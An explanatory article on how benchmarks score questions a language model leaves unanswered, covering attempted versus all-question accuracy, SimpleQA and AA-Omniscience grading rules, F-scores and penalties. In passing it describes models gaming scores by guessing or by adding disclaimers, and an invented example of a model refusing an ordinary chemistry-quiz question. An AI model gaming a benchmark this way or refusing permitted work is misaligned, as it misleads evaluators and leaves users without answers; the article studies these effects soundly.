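# Accuracy on attempted questions and accuracy on all questions: how to score and interpret the questions an AI model does not answer

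## Why evaluators report two accuracies

A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a great deal of it. Developers, researchers and customers commonly measure what a model knows with a question-and-answer benchmark, which is a fixed list of questions that each have a reference answer. The evaluator sends the model one question at a time and has a grader compare each reply with the reference answer. The grader can be a few lines of code if the questions are multiple-choice, but for free-text replies it is usually a second language model with written instructions. The evaluator then counts the right answers and publishes a percentage.

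A model's accuracy score depends on how the evaluator treats unanswered questions. A model may say it does not know, decline to discuss the subject, or ask for a missing document. Suppose a model answers 60 out of 100 questions and gets 45 right. Its accuracy is 45% on all questions and 75% on attempted questions. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one cannot work out the other.

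### Right, wrong and not attempted

Most benchmarks have marked each answer as either right or wrong and counted missing answers as wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded this way and gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where a language model scores replies from 1 to 10. The paper noted that even this marking scheme might score "I don't know" lower than a passable answer containing false statements.

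If a test gives one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model whose best guess has a probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average by guessing. Guessing therefore scores better on average than not answering whenever *p* is above zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a stranger's birthday, where a random date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guessed would get about ten right and about 3,640 wrong. It would still rank above a model with the same knowledge that always answered "I don't know".

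Kalai and his co-authors think this way of scoring helps explain why models keep producing confident falsehoods, known as hallucinations, because developers tune their models to do well on the leading tests. They repeated this argument in a journal article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The arithmetic holds for any right-or-wrong test, but how much of the guessing in actual models it explains is an empirical question that is harder to settle.

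A third outcome, "not attempted", separates missing answers from wrong ones. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in October 2024, did the most to spread its use among benchmarks. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the benchmark's 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. Human annotators wrote each question to have a single indisputable answer that was available by the end of 2023 and would not change over time. While writing a question, the annotator checked four replies from OpenAI's models and kept the question only if at least one reply was wrong. A second annotator then answered it independently, and the question stayed in the benchmark only if the two annotators' answers agreed.

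OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) reports that a third annotator answered a random sample of 1,000 questions and matched the agreed answer 94.4% of the time. After reviewing the mismatches by hand, OpenAI estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty. In *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), Haas, Yona and colleagues criticized the set for wrong reference answers and heavy repetition, including 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded. They cut the set to 1,000 questions and kept the three grades.

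In SimpleQA, a ChatGPT model grades each reply. It marks a reply correct if the reply contains the whole reference answer and contradicts none of it. It marks a reply incorrect if the reply contradicts the reference answer, however much it hedges. It marks a reply "not attempted" if the reply leaves out all or part of the reference answer without contradicting it. Wei and his co-authors read 300 graded replies, 100 from each category, and disagreed with the grader on two.

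Kalai and colleagues concede that three grades are still a simplification, because the scheme treats a nearly correct answer the same as a wildly invented one and does not record degrees of uncertainty. Some benchmarks have added a fourth label. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses "partially correct" for an answer that is accurate but not at the level of detail the question asked for. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes one test in which the grader can return "unknown" when it cannot tell whether the reply matches the reference. The arithmetic below needs only the basic three grades.

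### The definitions

Let *C* be the number of correct answers, *I* the number of incorrect answers, and *N* the number of non-attempts, which are responses that give no definite answer, whatever the reason. The test has *C* + *I* + *N* questions in total.

- All-question accuracy = *C* / (*C* + *I* + *N*)
- Attempted accuracy = *C* / (*C* + *I*)
- Attempt rate = (*C* + *I*) / (*C* + *I* + *N*)

Multiplying attempted accuracy by attempt rate cancels the term *C* + *I* and leaves *C* / (*C* + *I* + *N*). Hence:

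**all-question accuracy = attempted accuracy × attempt rate**

In the opening example, 75% × 60% = 45%. Because the attempt rate cannot exceed 100%, all-question accuracy cannot exceed attempted accuracy. If the model gets at least one answer right, the two accuracies are equal only when it attempts every question, and any two of the three figures determine the third, so readers can use the identity to check published tables.

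Evaluators use different terms. Wei and his co-authors write "overall correct" and "correct given attempted", while Cheng and colleagues report a "hedging rate", the share of questions not attempted.

A change in how often a model answers can raise either accuracy without any gain in knowledge. Guessing on every question raises all-question accuracy, as the birthday example showed, and skipping questions the model is less likely to get right can raise attempted accuracy. If a model answers one more question, with a probability *p* of getting it right, its expected attempted accuracy becomes (*C* + *p*) / (*C* + *I* + 1), which is higher than before only if *p* is greater than the current *C* / (*C* + *I*). A model whose answers are right 80% of the time therefore lowers its attempted accuracy, on average, by answering a question on which it has a 70% chance, even though many users would want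 that answer. At the extreme, a model that answered only the question it was surest of, out of 1,000, and got it right would have an attempted accuracy of 100% and an all-question accuracy of 0.1%.

Evaluators report both accuracies for a practical reason. To combine them into a single number, they would have to decide how much a wrong answer should count against a model, which is what F-scores and penalties are used for.

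### SimpleQA's results in 2024

The table below gives Wei and colleagues' results for eight models of that year, in per cent. The attempt rate is 100 minus the percentage of questions not attempted.

| Model | Correct (all-question accuracy) | Not attempted | Incorrect | Attempt rate | Attempted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 75.3 | 19.6 | 24.7 | 20.6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7 | 75.0 | 19.3 | 25.0 | 22.9 |
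| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5 | 39.6 | 36.9 | 60.4 | 38.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 35.0 | 36.1 | 65.0 | 44.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6 | 0.9 | 90.5 | 99.1 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 1.0 | 60.8 | 99.0 | 38.6 (printed as 38.0) |
| o1-mini | 8.1 | 28.5 | 63.4 | 71.5 | 11.3 |
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 9.2 | 48.1 | 90.8 | 47.0 |

GPT-4o's attempted accuracy differs here from the figure in the paper. Wei and his co-authors print 38.0%, which cannot be right because it is lower than the model's all-question accuracy of 38.2%. Dividing 38.2 by 99.0, the percentage of questions attempted, gives 38.6%, which also fits the F-score in the same row, so 38.0 is probably a misprint. The ranking is the same with either value.

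OpenAI's GPT-4o leads Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet by more than nine points in accuracy on all questions, but trails it by about six points on attempted questions. In numbers of questions, GPT-4o gave roughly 1,650 right answers and 2,630 wrong ones, and left 43 unanswered. Claude gave about 1,250 right answers and 1,560 wrong ones, and left some 1,510 unanswered. GPT-4o therefore gave about 400 more right answers than Claude, but also about 1,070 more wrong ones.

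All-question accuracy measures how likely a model is to answer a given question correctly. On SimpleQA, that chance is 38% for GPT-4o and 29% for Claude. Attempted accuracy measures how far to trust an answer the model has given, and 44.5% of Claude's answers were right. A user who can easily check answers, say by following a link, will mostly care about all-question accuracy. Attempted accuracy matters more to a user who means to act on an answer without checking it, and neither model would have been accurate enough for that on these questions.

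The scores are low partly because the annotators kept only questions that at least one OpenAI model had got wrong. This selection might also have put GPT-4o at a disadvantage against Claude. Wei and his co-authors took Claude's low scores as a sign that the questions were hard for leading models in general, which is reasonable but doesn't rule out a smaller bias.

The same model can rank first on both accuracies, as OpenAI's o1-preview did. It works through a problem at length before replying. Both o1 models skipped more questions than their GPT-4o counterparts, and OpenAI suggested that they might be using the extra reasoning to recognise what they did not know. The benefit was modest for o1-mini, which skipped 28.5% of the questions, compared with 0.9% for GPT-4o mini. Its accuracy on attempted questions was only 11.3%, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4o mini.

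Models from 2025 show the same pattern, sometimes more strongly. On the shortened question set, Haas and colleagues measured nearly equal attempted accuracies for GPT-5 (53.8%) and Claude Opus 4 (54.1%). But GPT-5 attempted 94.6% of the questions and Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5%, so their all-question accuracies were 50.9% and 19.2%. A reader who saw only the all-question accuracies would greatly underestimate how reliable Claude Opus 4 was on the questions it attempted. When Cheng and her co-authors tested models that could search the web, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest all-question accuracy, at 83.8%, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the highest attempted accuracy, at 89.7%.

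Error rates also depend on the denominator. Jackson and colleagues define a "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all the questions the model did not get fully right, including those it skipped. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and an all-question accuracy of 16%. Its wrong answers therefore made up 26% of the remaining 84% of questions, or about 22% of the whole test. This means the model was fully right on at most 16 of every 38 questions it attempted, or about 42%, so the 26% hallucination rate does not imply that 74% of its answers were sound.

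### What a non-attempt can mean

Neither accuracy measures how many questions the model would get right if it had to answer all of them. In the SimpleQA results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet skipped 1,510 questions, and estimating how many of those it would have got right requires further assumptions or tests.

The attempt rate also depends on the test conditions. In AA-Omniscience, the evaluators instruct every model to answer only if it is confident, and the lowest attempt rate they recorded was 42%. Models may still guess despite such an instruction. When Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three tries. Access to tools can also change the rate. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini attempted about 32% of factual questions when it had to rely on memory, and about 78% in a separate test where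 it had a search engine. The comparison is loose because the two tests use different questions, but it is still a reason not to treat the 32% as a fixed trait of the model.

A more basic difficulty is that *N* counts every question that did not get an answer, whatever the reason. *Cortex* (2026) still uses SimpleQA's three grades, and its grading instructions put admissions of ignorance, refusals and replies too vague to judge under one label. The table lists the main causes, each with an invented example.

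| Cause | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Not knowing | Asked in what year a small Norwegian lighthouse first operated, the model replies that it is not sure enough to name one. |
| Refusal | Asked in a chemistry quiz which gas forms when bleach meets acid, the model declines to discuss toxic gases. |
| Self-disclaimer | Asked for the best move in a chess position, the model replies that it is only a language model and cannot play chess. |
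| Missing tool or input | Asked which country has the tallest bar in a chart, the model replies that it sees no chart, because the test software failed to attach it. |
| Filter block | A separate safety classifier stops a question about a virus before the model receives it, and the log contains only a notice of the block. |
| Technical fault | The connection times out and the log contains an empty reply. |

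All six causes of non-attempts lower the attempt rate and all-question accuracy in the same way, and all-question accuracy still equals the attempt rate times accuracy on attempted questions. But they justify different conclusions about the model. A non-attempt is a sign of good judgement about its own knowledge only when the model does not know the answer. A self-disclaimer may be true or false. A filter block or a timeout comes from the system around the model, and the model might have answered the question easily.

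Even in a test of harmless trivia, models leave questions unanswered for different reasons. Wei and his co-authors give two sample replies that would be graded "not attempted". One is an admission of not knowing, and the other is an instruction to look the answer up on the internet. OpenAI had run its models on SimpleQA without a browser, so they could not look answers up themselves. An evaluator who wants to interpret the attempt rate, rather than just report it, has to count each cause separately.

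## Deciding which responses count as attempts

Before counting the causes of non-attempts, an evaluator has to decide which replies are attempts. Many are hard to classify: a model may say it is unsure and then name an answer, offer three candidates, give half of what the question asked for, or run out of tokens before it finishes reasoning. A careful evaluator writes a rule for such cases, chooses a grader to apply it, checks the grader's labels against a person's on a sample of replies, and publishes the rule with the score.

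Marking a non-answer as incorrect instead of "not attempted" lowers attempted accuracy but does not change all-question accuracy. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, and does not answer the other 20. Five of those 20 replies consist only of a disclaimer such as "I am only a language model and cannot look that up". If the grader marks these five as "not attempted", the model has attempted 80 questions and its attempted accuracy is 60/80, or 75%. Marking them as incorrect raises the number of attempts to 85 and lowers attempted accuracy to 60/85, or 70.6%. All-question accuracy is 60% either way, because it treats wrong answers and non-attempts alike.

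Moving *k* replies from "not attempted" to "incorrect" changes attempted accuracy from *C* / (*C* + *I*) to *C* / (*C* + *I* + *k*), so relabeling the same five replies lowers accuracy more for a model that attempts few questions. A model with 15 correct and 5 incorrect answers also starts at 75%, but five more errors would lower its accuracy to 60%.

### The rule for hard cases

SimpleQA counts a hedged wrong answer as incorrect and a reply that names no answer as not attempted. Wei and colleagues print their full grader instructions, which include worked examples. Most of the examples concern the names of Barack Obama's children, for which the reference answer is Malia and Sasha.

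When a response contains both a disclaimer and an answer, the grader should label it by the answer. For a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, SimpleQA's grader has to mark as correct a reply that most people would say Malia and Sasha but that the model would need to double-check. It has to mark as incorrect a reply that Obama's child may be called James, even if the model adds that its information could be out of date. "I am only a language model, but I think it is James" should also be marked incorrect. If a disclaimer could turn a wrong answer into a non-attempt, a model could protect its accuracy on attempted questions by adding a disclaimer to every reply.

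Other evaluators classify attempts differently. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) describes a method for training models to recognise unreliable reasoning. Its grading instructions count some answers with caveats as abstentions, including an approximate answer with a disclaimer about the model's knowledge cutoff. This makes sense for questions that have no good answer, where the evaluator wants to know whether the model recognised that. On a factual test with reference answers, the same rule would remove some wrong answers from the attempts and so raise attempted accuracy. Abstention rates from the two kinds of test are therefore not comparable.

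A disclaimer with no answer is a non-attempt. In one of SimpleQA's examples, the model is asked for the names of Obama's children and replies that it cannot answer without searching the web, then correctly adds that he has two children. But if the model says it does not know the names and adds that he has three children, SimpleQA's grader has to mark the reply incorrect, because the remark is false. Haas and colleagues kept this example in SimpleQA Verified, although they also told the grader to consider only the direct answer. An evaluator who wants attempted accuracy to cover only answers to the question asked could reasonably label this reply "not attempted".

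The two versions of SimpleQA differ in how they grade replies with several candidates. In one example, the model offers Malia and Sasha, then Malia and Jackie, then Joey and Malia as the names of Barack Obama's children, without choosing. The original version (Wei et al.) marks this reply incorrect, while the newer one (Haas et al.) marks it not attempted. The newer version counts a list of candidates as an answer only if the model eventually settles on one, so that a model gains nothing by listing guesses in the hope that one is right. Jackson et al. also use "not attempted" for a reply in which the model says it does not know who proposed a thought experiment, but that it could have been either of two philosophers. The newer rule is better, because a reply that picks none of its candidates does not commit to an answer.

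Partial answers need examples as well as a definition. When the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, SimpleQA's grader is told to mark the bare reply "Malia" as incorrect, but to mark a reply that names Malia and expresses uncertainty about the other child as not attempted. By the written definition, both would be non-attempts, since neither contradicts the reference answer. The example evidently treats a bare "Malia" as a claim that the list is complete. Numbers raise a similar problem. If the reference answer is 120,000, "113k" is incorrect while "around 100k" is not attempted. If an evaluator labels partially correct answers separately, as Jackson and colleagues do, those answers should still count as attempts, because the model committed to an answer.

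### Empty, unreadable and cut-off replies

Some replies contain nothing to grade. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* explains how Inspect, the UK government's AI Security Institute's software for testing AI models, handles them. Inspect has one label for wrong or unusable output and another, "no answer", for an empty reply or a refusal that the scorer detects. Both score zero and stay in the denominator. If the grader's verdict is unreadable, Inspect leaves the question unscored and excludes it from the accuracy calculation.

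In the policy's four-question example, the model gets one question right and one wrong, the scoring code crashes on another, and the grader returns an unreadable verdict on the last. If the run continues after the crash, Inspect reports an accuracy of 50%, based on two questions. Readers need the number of scored questions to see that the other two were left out. By default, Inspect also averages repeated runs of each question before computing the metrics, which turns "no answer" into a zero and can lose the information needed for an attempt rate. To separate non-attempts from errors, an evaluator has to keep the original labels.

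Inspect counts a reply in the wrong format as incorrect. This is fair if following the format is part of the task, but otherwise it can count a right answer as wrong. *Seeking in Space* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning in models that process images, allows only two repairs and applies them to every model. If the final message is empty but the model's reasoning field consists of a well-formed reply, the benchmark uses that reply. If a reply contains answers but lacks the field that names the model's action, the benchmark accepts the answers.

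A reply may also stop because the model has reached its output limit, which evaluators set in tokens (word fragments). Reasoning and the final answer often share this limit. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of legal document understanding, reports 17 replies in which a Qwen model used all 32,768 tokens without giving a final answer. The researchers class these as "budget-exhausted" and separate them from requests that returned nothing.

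Evaluators have treated such replies as incorrect, as unanswered, or as missing data. The choice can affect scores considerably. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026), 49 of 450 replies from Qwen models to mathematics problems reached the 2,048-token limit without giving a final answer. The table illustrates the effect using a hypothetical 300 correct replies among the other 401.

| Treatment of the 49 cut-off replies | All-question accuracy | Attempted accuracy |
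|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Not attempted | 66.7% | 74.8% |
| Left out of the test | 74.8% | 74.8% |

Excluding cut-off replies is the riskiest choice for a test of knowledge or reasoning, because models may well hit the length limit more often on hard problems. It is easier to defend in *LatentMD* (2026), which tests whether models produce well-formed formatted text, because a cut-off reply is little evidence of how the model would have finished. *LatentMD* still dropped one model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, from its main analysis because 803 of its 4,179 replies (19.2%) hit the limit.

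On a question-and-answer test, the most informative label for a reply cut off by the token limit is "not attempted" with a note of the cause, but raising the limit is better. DeepSeek models left 5 of 300 mathematics replies without a final answer with a limit of 2,048 tokens, and none with a limit of 8,192. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) recommends a limit high enough to keep cut-off replies below 5%, after finding rates of 65% and 57% on two common benchmarks. *Seeking in Space* is more lenient. It counts cut-off replies as unanswered and excludes a result from the ranking only when more than 15% of a model's replies are cut off.

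### Choosing and checking a grader

String matching, in which a program looks for fixed words or an answer letter, takes little compute and gives the same result every time. It works well when replies keep to a format. In *Unsolvability Ceiling*, a program that looked for exact matches failed to read 12.4% of one small model's replies on a multiple-choice benchmark and 5.4% of a larger model's, which made the small model look worse by comparison. Free text is harder to match correctly. For example, a program that treated "not sure" as an abstention would throw out a reply in which the model says it is not sure but that most people would say Malia and Sasha.

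A language model can use the whole sentence to grade a reply, but it also makes mistakes, and measuring how many requires a comparison with human labels. Wei and his co-authors found two disagreements in 300 replies, but their check was informal. Their sample also held equal numbers of each grade, whereas GPT-4o left only 43 questions unanswered and got about 2,630 wrong. If the grader had mislabelled 1% of those wrong answers as non-attempts, it would have added 26 to the 43. A small overall error rate can therefore badly distort an attempt rate when one label is rare.

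Other checks found lower agreement. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compares a model's labels for refusals with labels that two of the researchers had agreed on, and 95 of 100 matched. That percentage makes the model look more reliable than it is, because 77 of the 100 replies were non-compliant, so a model that labeled every reply non-compliant would have matched 77 times. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.857, on a scale where zero is agreement no better than chance and one is perfect agreement.

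The direction of the grader's errors also matters, because attempted accuracy comes out too high if graders mistake hedged wrong answers for abstentions. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents refrain from acting when they should, the grader disagreed with the majority of three human annotators on 4 of 200 replies. In all four, it marked an abstention where the majority saw none, which raised the abstention rate by two percentage points. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports 16 disagreements in 100 replies, 10 of them in the same direction. This second check is weaker evidence about graders in general because it used only one human annotator and GPT-4o-mini graded its own replies.

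Evaluators can also search for cases their rule doesn't cover. Haas and colleagues had SimpleQA's grader mark each reply ten times at a setting that makes its output more random, then read the replies with the most disagreement. Two of the patterns they found concerned what counts as an attempt. In one, a model claimed it could find no trace of a Colombian footballer. In the other, a model objected that a television series never states how long a character worked in his department, although the reference answer was seven years. Haas and colleagues added more examples of such evasions to the grader's instructions. *AgentAbstain* describes a similar fix, made after its grader failed to recognise agents that blocked a problematic step but completed the safe parts of a task. After a change like this, the evaluator should check the grader again on new replies.

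### A scorer that rewarded refusals

Even a grader that recognises refusals can score them incorrectly. *Eywa* (Joshi, 2026) describes this problem in a test of a memory system for AI agents on LoCoMo, a benchmark of 1,986 questions about long conversations. Of these, 1,540 have answers and 446 are adversarial questions that the system should decline to answer.

Joshi's scorer could give credit when the model refused and the exact text of the reference answer did not appear in the passages the memory system retrieved. This is sensible for an adversarial question, but the passages for an answerable question may contain the answer in other words. For example, if the reference answer is "a rescue dog" and a retrieved message reads "we brought Biscuit home from the shelter, and he barked all night", a model that declined to answer could earn credit even though the answer is in the message.

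Joshi's correction, called refusal-aware F1, is:

- 0, if the reply is a refusal
- F1(reply, reference answer), otherwise

F1 here measures the word overlap between the reply and the reference answer. The printed formula gives every refusal a zero, but Joshi intends this penalty only for answerable questions and counts refusals as correct on adversarial ones. An evaluator who copied the formula without this condition would give correct refusals a zero. Joshi uses the measure to diagnose problems, and the main LoCoMo result is accuracy as judged by another model.

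### How the prompt sets the attempt rate

The instructions that come with a question can change the attempt rate more than any grading rule. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks on many models, changed its instructions for SimpleQA Verified on 27 August 2026. It now tells models "This is a guessing game, not a test" and that wrong answers carry no penalty, and asks for a single best guess. Epoch AI chose this wording after testing nine candidate wordings, and the question with no instructions, on 12 models.

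When given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the 1,000 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Haiku could not have scored above 18% on all questions, however many it could have answered correctly. Among the models Epoch retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch withdrew the old scores and reports only accuracy on all questions, because it is easier to interpret.

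Haas and colleagues keep the three grades and a score that combines both accuracies. In their results, the attempt rate ranged from 33.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 99.3% for o3 and GPT-4.1. Jackson and colleagues instruct the model to answer only when confident, whereas Epoch's prompt asks for guesses. Epoch's prompt is better for measuring how much a model can recall, but because it asks for guesses, it cannot be used to measure how often the model would mislead a user by guessing. Scores under different prompts are not comparable, even when the questions and the grader are the same.

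### Publishing the rule

Other evaluators can reproduce an attempt rate only if the original evaluator publishes the question prompt, the full grading instructions with their examples, the grader model and its settings, the output limit, and the count for each label.

Haas and colleagues published enough detail for others to check their results fairly closely. Inspect Evals, a collection of benchmarks for the UK AI Security Institute's software, includes a reimplementation of their benchmark. Its *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified* compares the reimplementation's results for GPT-5 nano with the paper's. The attempt rate was 42.2% in both. All-question accuracy was 10.8%, against 10.2% in the paper, and attempted accuracy was 25.6%, against 24.2%. The difference is six more correct answers among 422 attempts, which could easily be chance. The comparison covers only one model, and that model may have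 skipped different questions each time even though the totals match.

The paper does not specify an output limit, so the reimplementers set one of 128,000 tokens. By default, their software also has the model under test grade its own answers unless the evaluator names a grader. Two models tested this way would have different graders, which could account for part of any difference in their attempt rates.

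## Combining correct, wrong and skipped answers into one score

Every formula for a combined score sets a penalty for answering wrongly instead of skipping, and in plain accuracy that penalty is zero. A useful way to compare the formulas is to work out when guessing on a skipped question would raise a model's expected score.

As before, *C*, *I* and *N* are the numbers of correct answers, incorrect answers and non-attempts, and *p* is the probability that a guess is right. Let *T* = *C* + *I* + *N* be the total number of questions, and let *w* be the points an evaluator deducts for each wrong answer.

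| Score | Formula | A guess pays if *p* is above | Score of a model that never answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-question accuracy | *C* / *T* | 0 | 0 |
| Attempted accuracy | *C* / (*C* + *I*) | the model's current attempted accuracy | undefined |
| F-score | 2*C* / (*T* + *C* + *I*) | half the model's current F-score | 0 |
| Penalty score | (*C* − *wI*) / *T* | *w* / (1 + *w*) | 0 |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | *I* / (*T* − *C*) | never pays | 0%, the best possible |

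### The F-score

Wei and colleagues combine the two accuracies into an F-score, which is their harmonic mean: 2 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. The reciprocals are *T*/*C* and (*C* + *I*)/*C*, so

**F = 2 / (*T*/*C* + (*C* + *I*)/*C*) = 2*C* / (*T* + *C* + *I*)**

On SimpleQA, GPT-4o answered 38.2 of every 100 questions correctly and attempted 99.0, so its F-score is 76.4/199.0, or 38.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9 correctly and attempted 65.0, so its F-score is 57.8/165.0, or 35.0%. GPT-4o therefore has the higher F-score, although Claude was right on a larger share of the questions it attempted.

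Wei and his co-authors illustrate the trade-off with two hypothetical models. One answers every question and gets 30% right, for an F-score of 30%. The other gets 80% of its attempts right and needs to answer only about 19% of all questions correctly to reach the same F-score. On 1,000 questions, the first model would give 300 right answers and 700 wrong ones, and the second would give 190 right and about 48 wrong. Someone who had to act on the answers would be unlikely to find the two models equally useful.

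To see when a guess pays, suppose a model answers one of the questions it had skipped. *T* stays the same, the number of attempts rises by one whether or not the guess is right, and the expected number of correct answers becomes *C* + *p*. Writing *D* for the old denominator, *T* + *C* + *I*, the expected F-score is 2(*C* + *p*) / (*D* + 1). This is higher than the old score, 2*C*/*D*, when

(*C* + *p*)*D* > *C*(*D* + 1), which simplifies to *p* > *C*/*D* = F/2.

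Wei and his co-authors prove a weaker result, that guessing raises the expected F-score whenever the model has a better than even chance of being right. They credit Kalai with pointing out the problem. The exact threshold is half the model's F-score, so it is never above 50%, and for most models it is much lower. It is 19.2% for GPT-4o and 17.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Suppose Claude had guessed on the 35% of questions it skipped, with a 20% chance of being right on each. It would have added 7 right answers and 28 wrong ones per 100 questions, and its F-score would have risen from 35.0% to 35.9%. The chance of being right that a guess needs in order to raise the score is lowest for the weakest models. GPT-4o mini, with an F-score of 8.6%, would raise its score on average with any guess that had a better than 4.3% chance of being right.

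### Deducting points for wrong answers

Wei and his co-authors also suggest a score without this loophole. A correct answer earns one point, a non-attempt earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *w* points. A guess with probability *p* of being correct then earns *p* − *w*(1 − *p*) points on average, so guessing raises the expected score only when *p* is above *w*/(1 + *w*). This threshold is 50% with a penalty of 1 and 90% with a penalty of 9, and it does not depend on how well the model does on the rest of the test. However, the evaluator has to choose the penalty, and Wei and his co-authors admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

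The table applies several penalties to four of the SimpleQA results. Scores are in points per 100 questions.

| Penalty *w* | A guess pays above | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-preview | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 38.2 | 28.9 | 42.7 | 5.1 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 23.0 | 19.9 | 30.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 7.8 | 10.9 | 18.7 | −4.7 |
| 1 | 50% | −22.6 | −7.2 | −5.4 | −14.5 |
| 3 | 75% | −144.2 | −79.4 | −101.6 | −53.7 |
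| 9 | 90% | −509.0 | −296.0 | −390.2 | −171.3 |

Per 100 questions, GPT-4o gave 9.3 more right answers than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 24.7 more wrong ones, so it is ahead only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below 9.3/24.7, or about 0.38. For a model with an F-score of F, the guessing threshold is the same as under a penalty of F/(2 − F), which is 0.24 for GPT-4o and 0.21 for Claude. Both are below 0.38, so the F-score ranks GPT-4o first.

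Large penalties produce odd rankings when the questions are hard. At a penalty of 3, Claude 3 Haiku beats the other three models even though it answered only 5% of the questions correctly, because it skipped three-quarters of them. A model that skipped every question would score zero and beat all four at any penalty of 1 or more. The table applies each penalty to the same set of replies, but a model told the penalty in advance might have answered differently.

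### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

AA-Omniscience, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis released in November 2025, uses a penalty of 1. Jackson and colleagues built its 6,000 questions with an automated agent that drew facts from authoritative sources in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The agent ran on GPT-5, which they acknowledge might favour models from the same family. Their main measure, the Omniscience Index, is

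**net score = 100 × (*C* − *I*) / *T***

It runs from −100 to 100. Partially correct answers count towards *T* but neither earn nor lose points.

Only three of the first 36 models scored above zero, led by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest all-question accuracy, at 39%, but Grok 4 was wrong on about 39% of the questions and GPT-5 on about 49%, so GPT-5's net score was around −10. A model that declined every question would have come fourth, with a score of zero. Jackson and his co-authors point this out and suggest that a later version could halve the penalty for wrong answers, which would lower the guessing threshold from 50% to 33%. A model that answered everything and got half right would then score 25 instead of zero.

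The benchmark's prompt encourages models to abstain when unsure but does not specify the penalty for a wrong answer. A cautious model could reasonably conclude that it should skip a question it has a 60% chance of answering correctly, even though skipping would lower its expected net score.

The benchmark's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that are not fully correct, so a model can never lower its rate by answering a question it had skipped. A wrong answer adds to the numerator, and a right answer shrinks the denominator. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and skips 40. Its rate is 10/50, or 20%. If a later version correctly answers 20 of the skipped questions and its other responses stay the same, its rate rises to 10/30, or 33%, even though it still gets only 10 wrong.

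A small model that rarely answers can therefore have the lowest rate. On 16 September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the leaderboard that Jackson and colleagues introduced, at 1%, and the next model was at 12%. MiniCPM5-1B, from the Chinese lab OpenBMB, is very small by current standards, with about one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026), it declined the vast majority of the questions and had a net score of −1. Similar-sized models that attempted more questions scored between −70 and −89.

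A net score of −1 and a hallucination rate of 1% also mean that the model got at most about 1% of the questions right, allowing for rounding. This is because the net score equals accuracy minus the hallucination rate times the share of questions not answered correctly. For example, a model that gave 10 right answers and 60 wrong ones on 6,000 questions would have both figures, and six out of seven of its answers would be wrong.

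On the page for OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-1B*, one user took the low rate as a sign of knowledge and asked why such a small model was beating the leading ones and whether it was nearly an ideal database. Someone who appeared to be one of the developers replied that small models can get a low rate by often refusing to answer or saying they do not know, and advised reading it together with the answer rate and accuracy.

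Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that MiniCPM5-2B, a larger model in the same series, attempted 29% of the questions and got 8% of all questions right. Its hallucination rate was 22%, so it was wrong on about 20% of all questions and about seven in ten of those it attempted. Its net score was −12. Qwen3.5 9B got twice as many questions right but scored −53 because it attempted far more. Artificial Analysis describes MiniCPM5-1B's abstaining as the more honest approach. Abstaining also does less harm to users who cannot check answers, but it does not make the few answers these models give trustworthy.

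### Standings in November 2026

Artificial Analysis replaced the question set in October 2026 with version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become so easy that they no longer separated the models. Most models therefore score lower on it, so scores on the two versions are not comparable. The company publishes some of the questions and keeps the rest private. Across 86 models, net scores on the two parts differed by an average of only 0.2 points, which is some evidence that models had not memorized the public part.

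The table lists the leading models in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) as of 1 November 2026. The words in brackets are settings for how much reasoning a model does, and the Claude entries include a fallback model for blocked requests.

| Place | Net score | All-question accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (high), 54 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 68% | Gemini 4 Argon (high), 4% |
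| 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 (max), 48 | Claude Fable 5.1 (xhigh), 67% | Gemini 4 Carbon (high), 11% |
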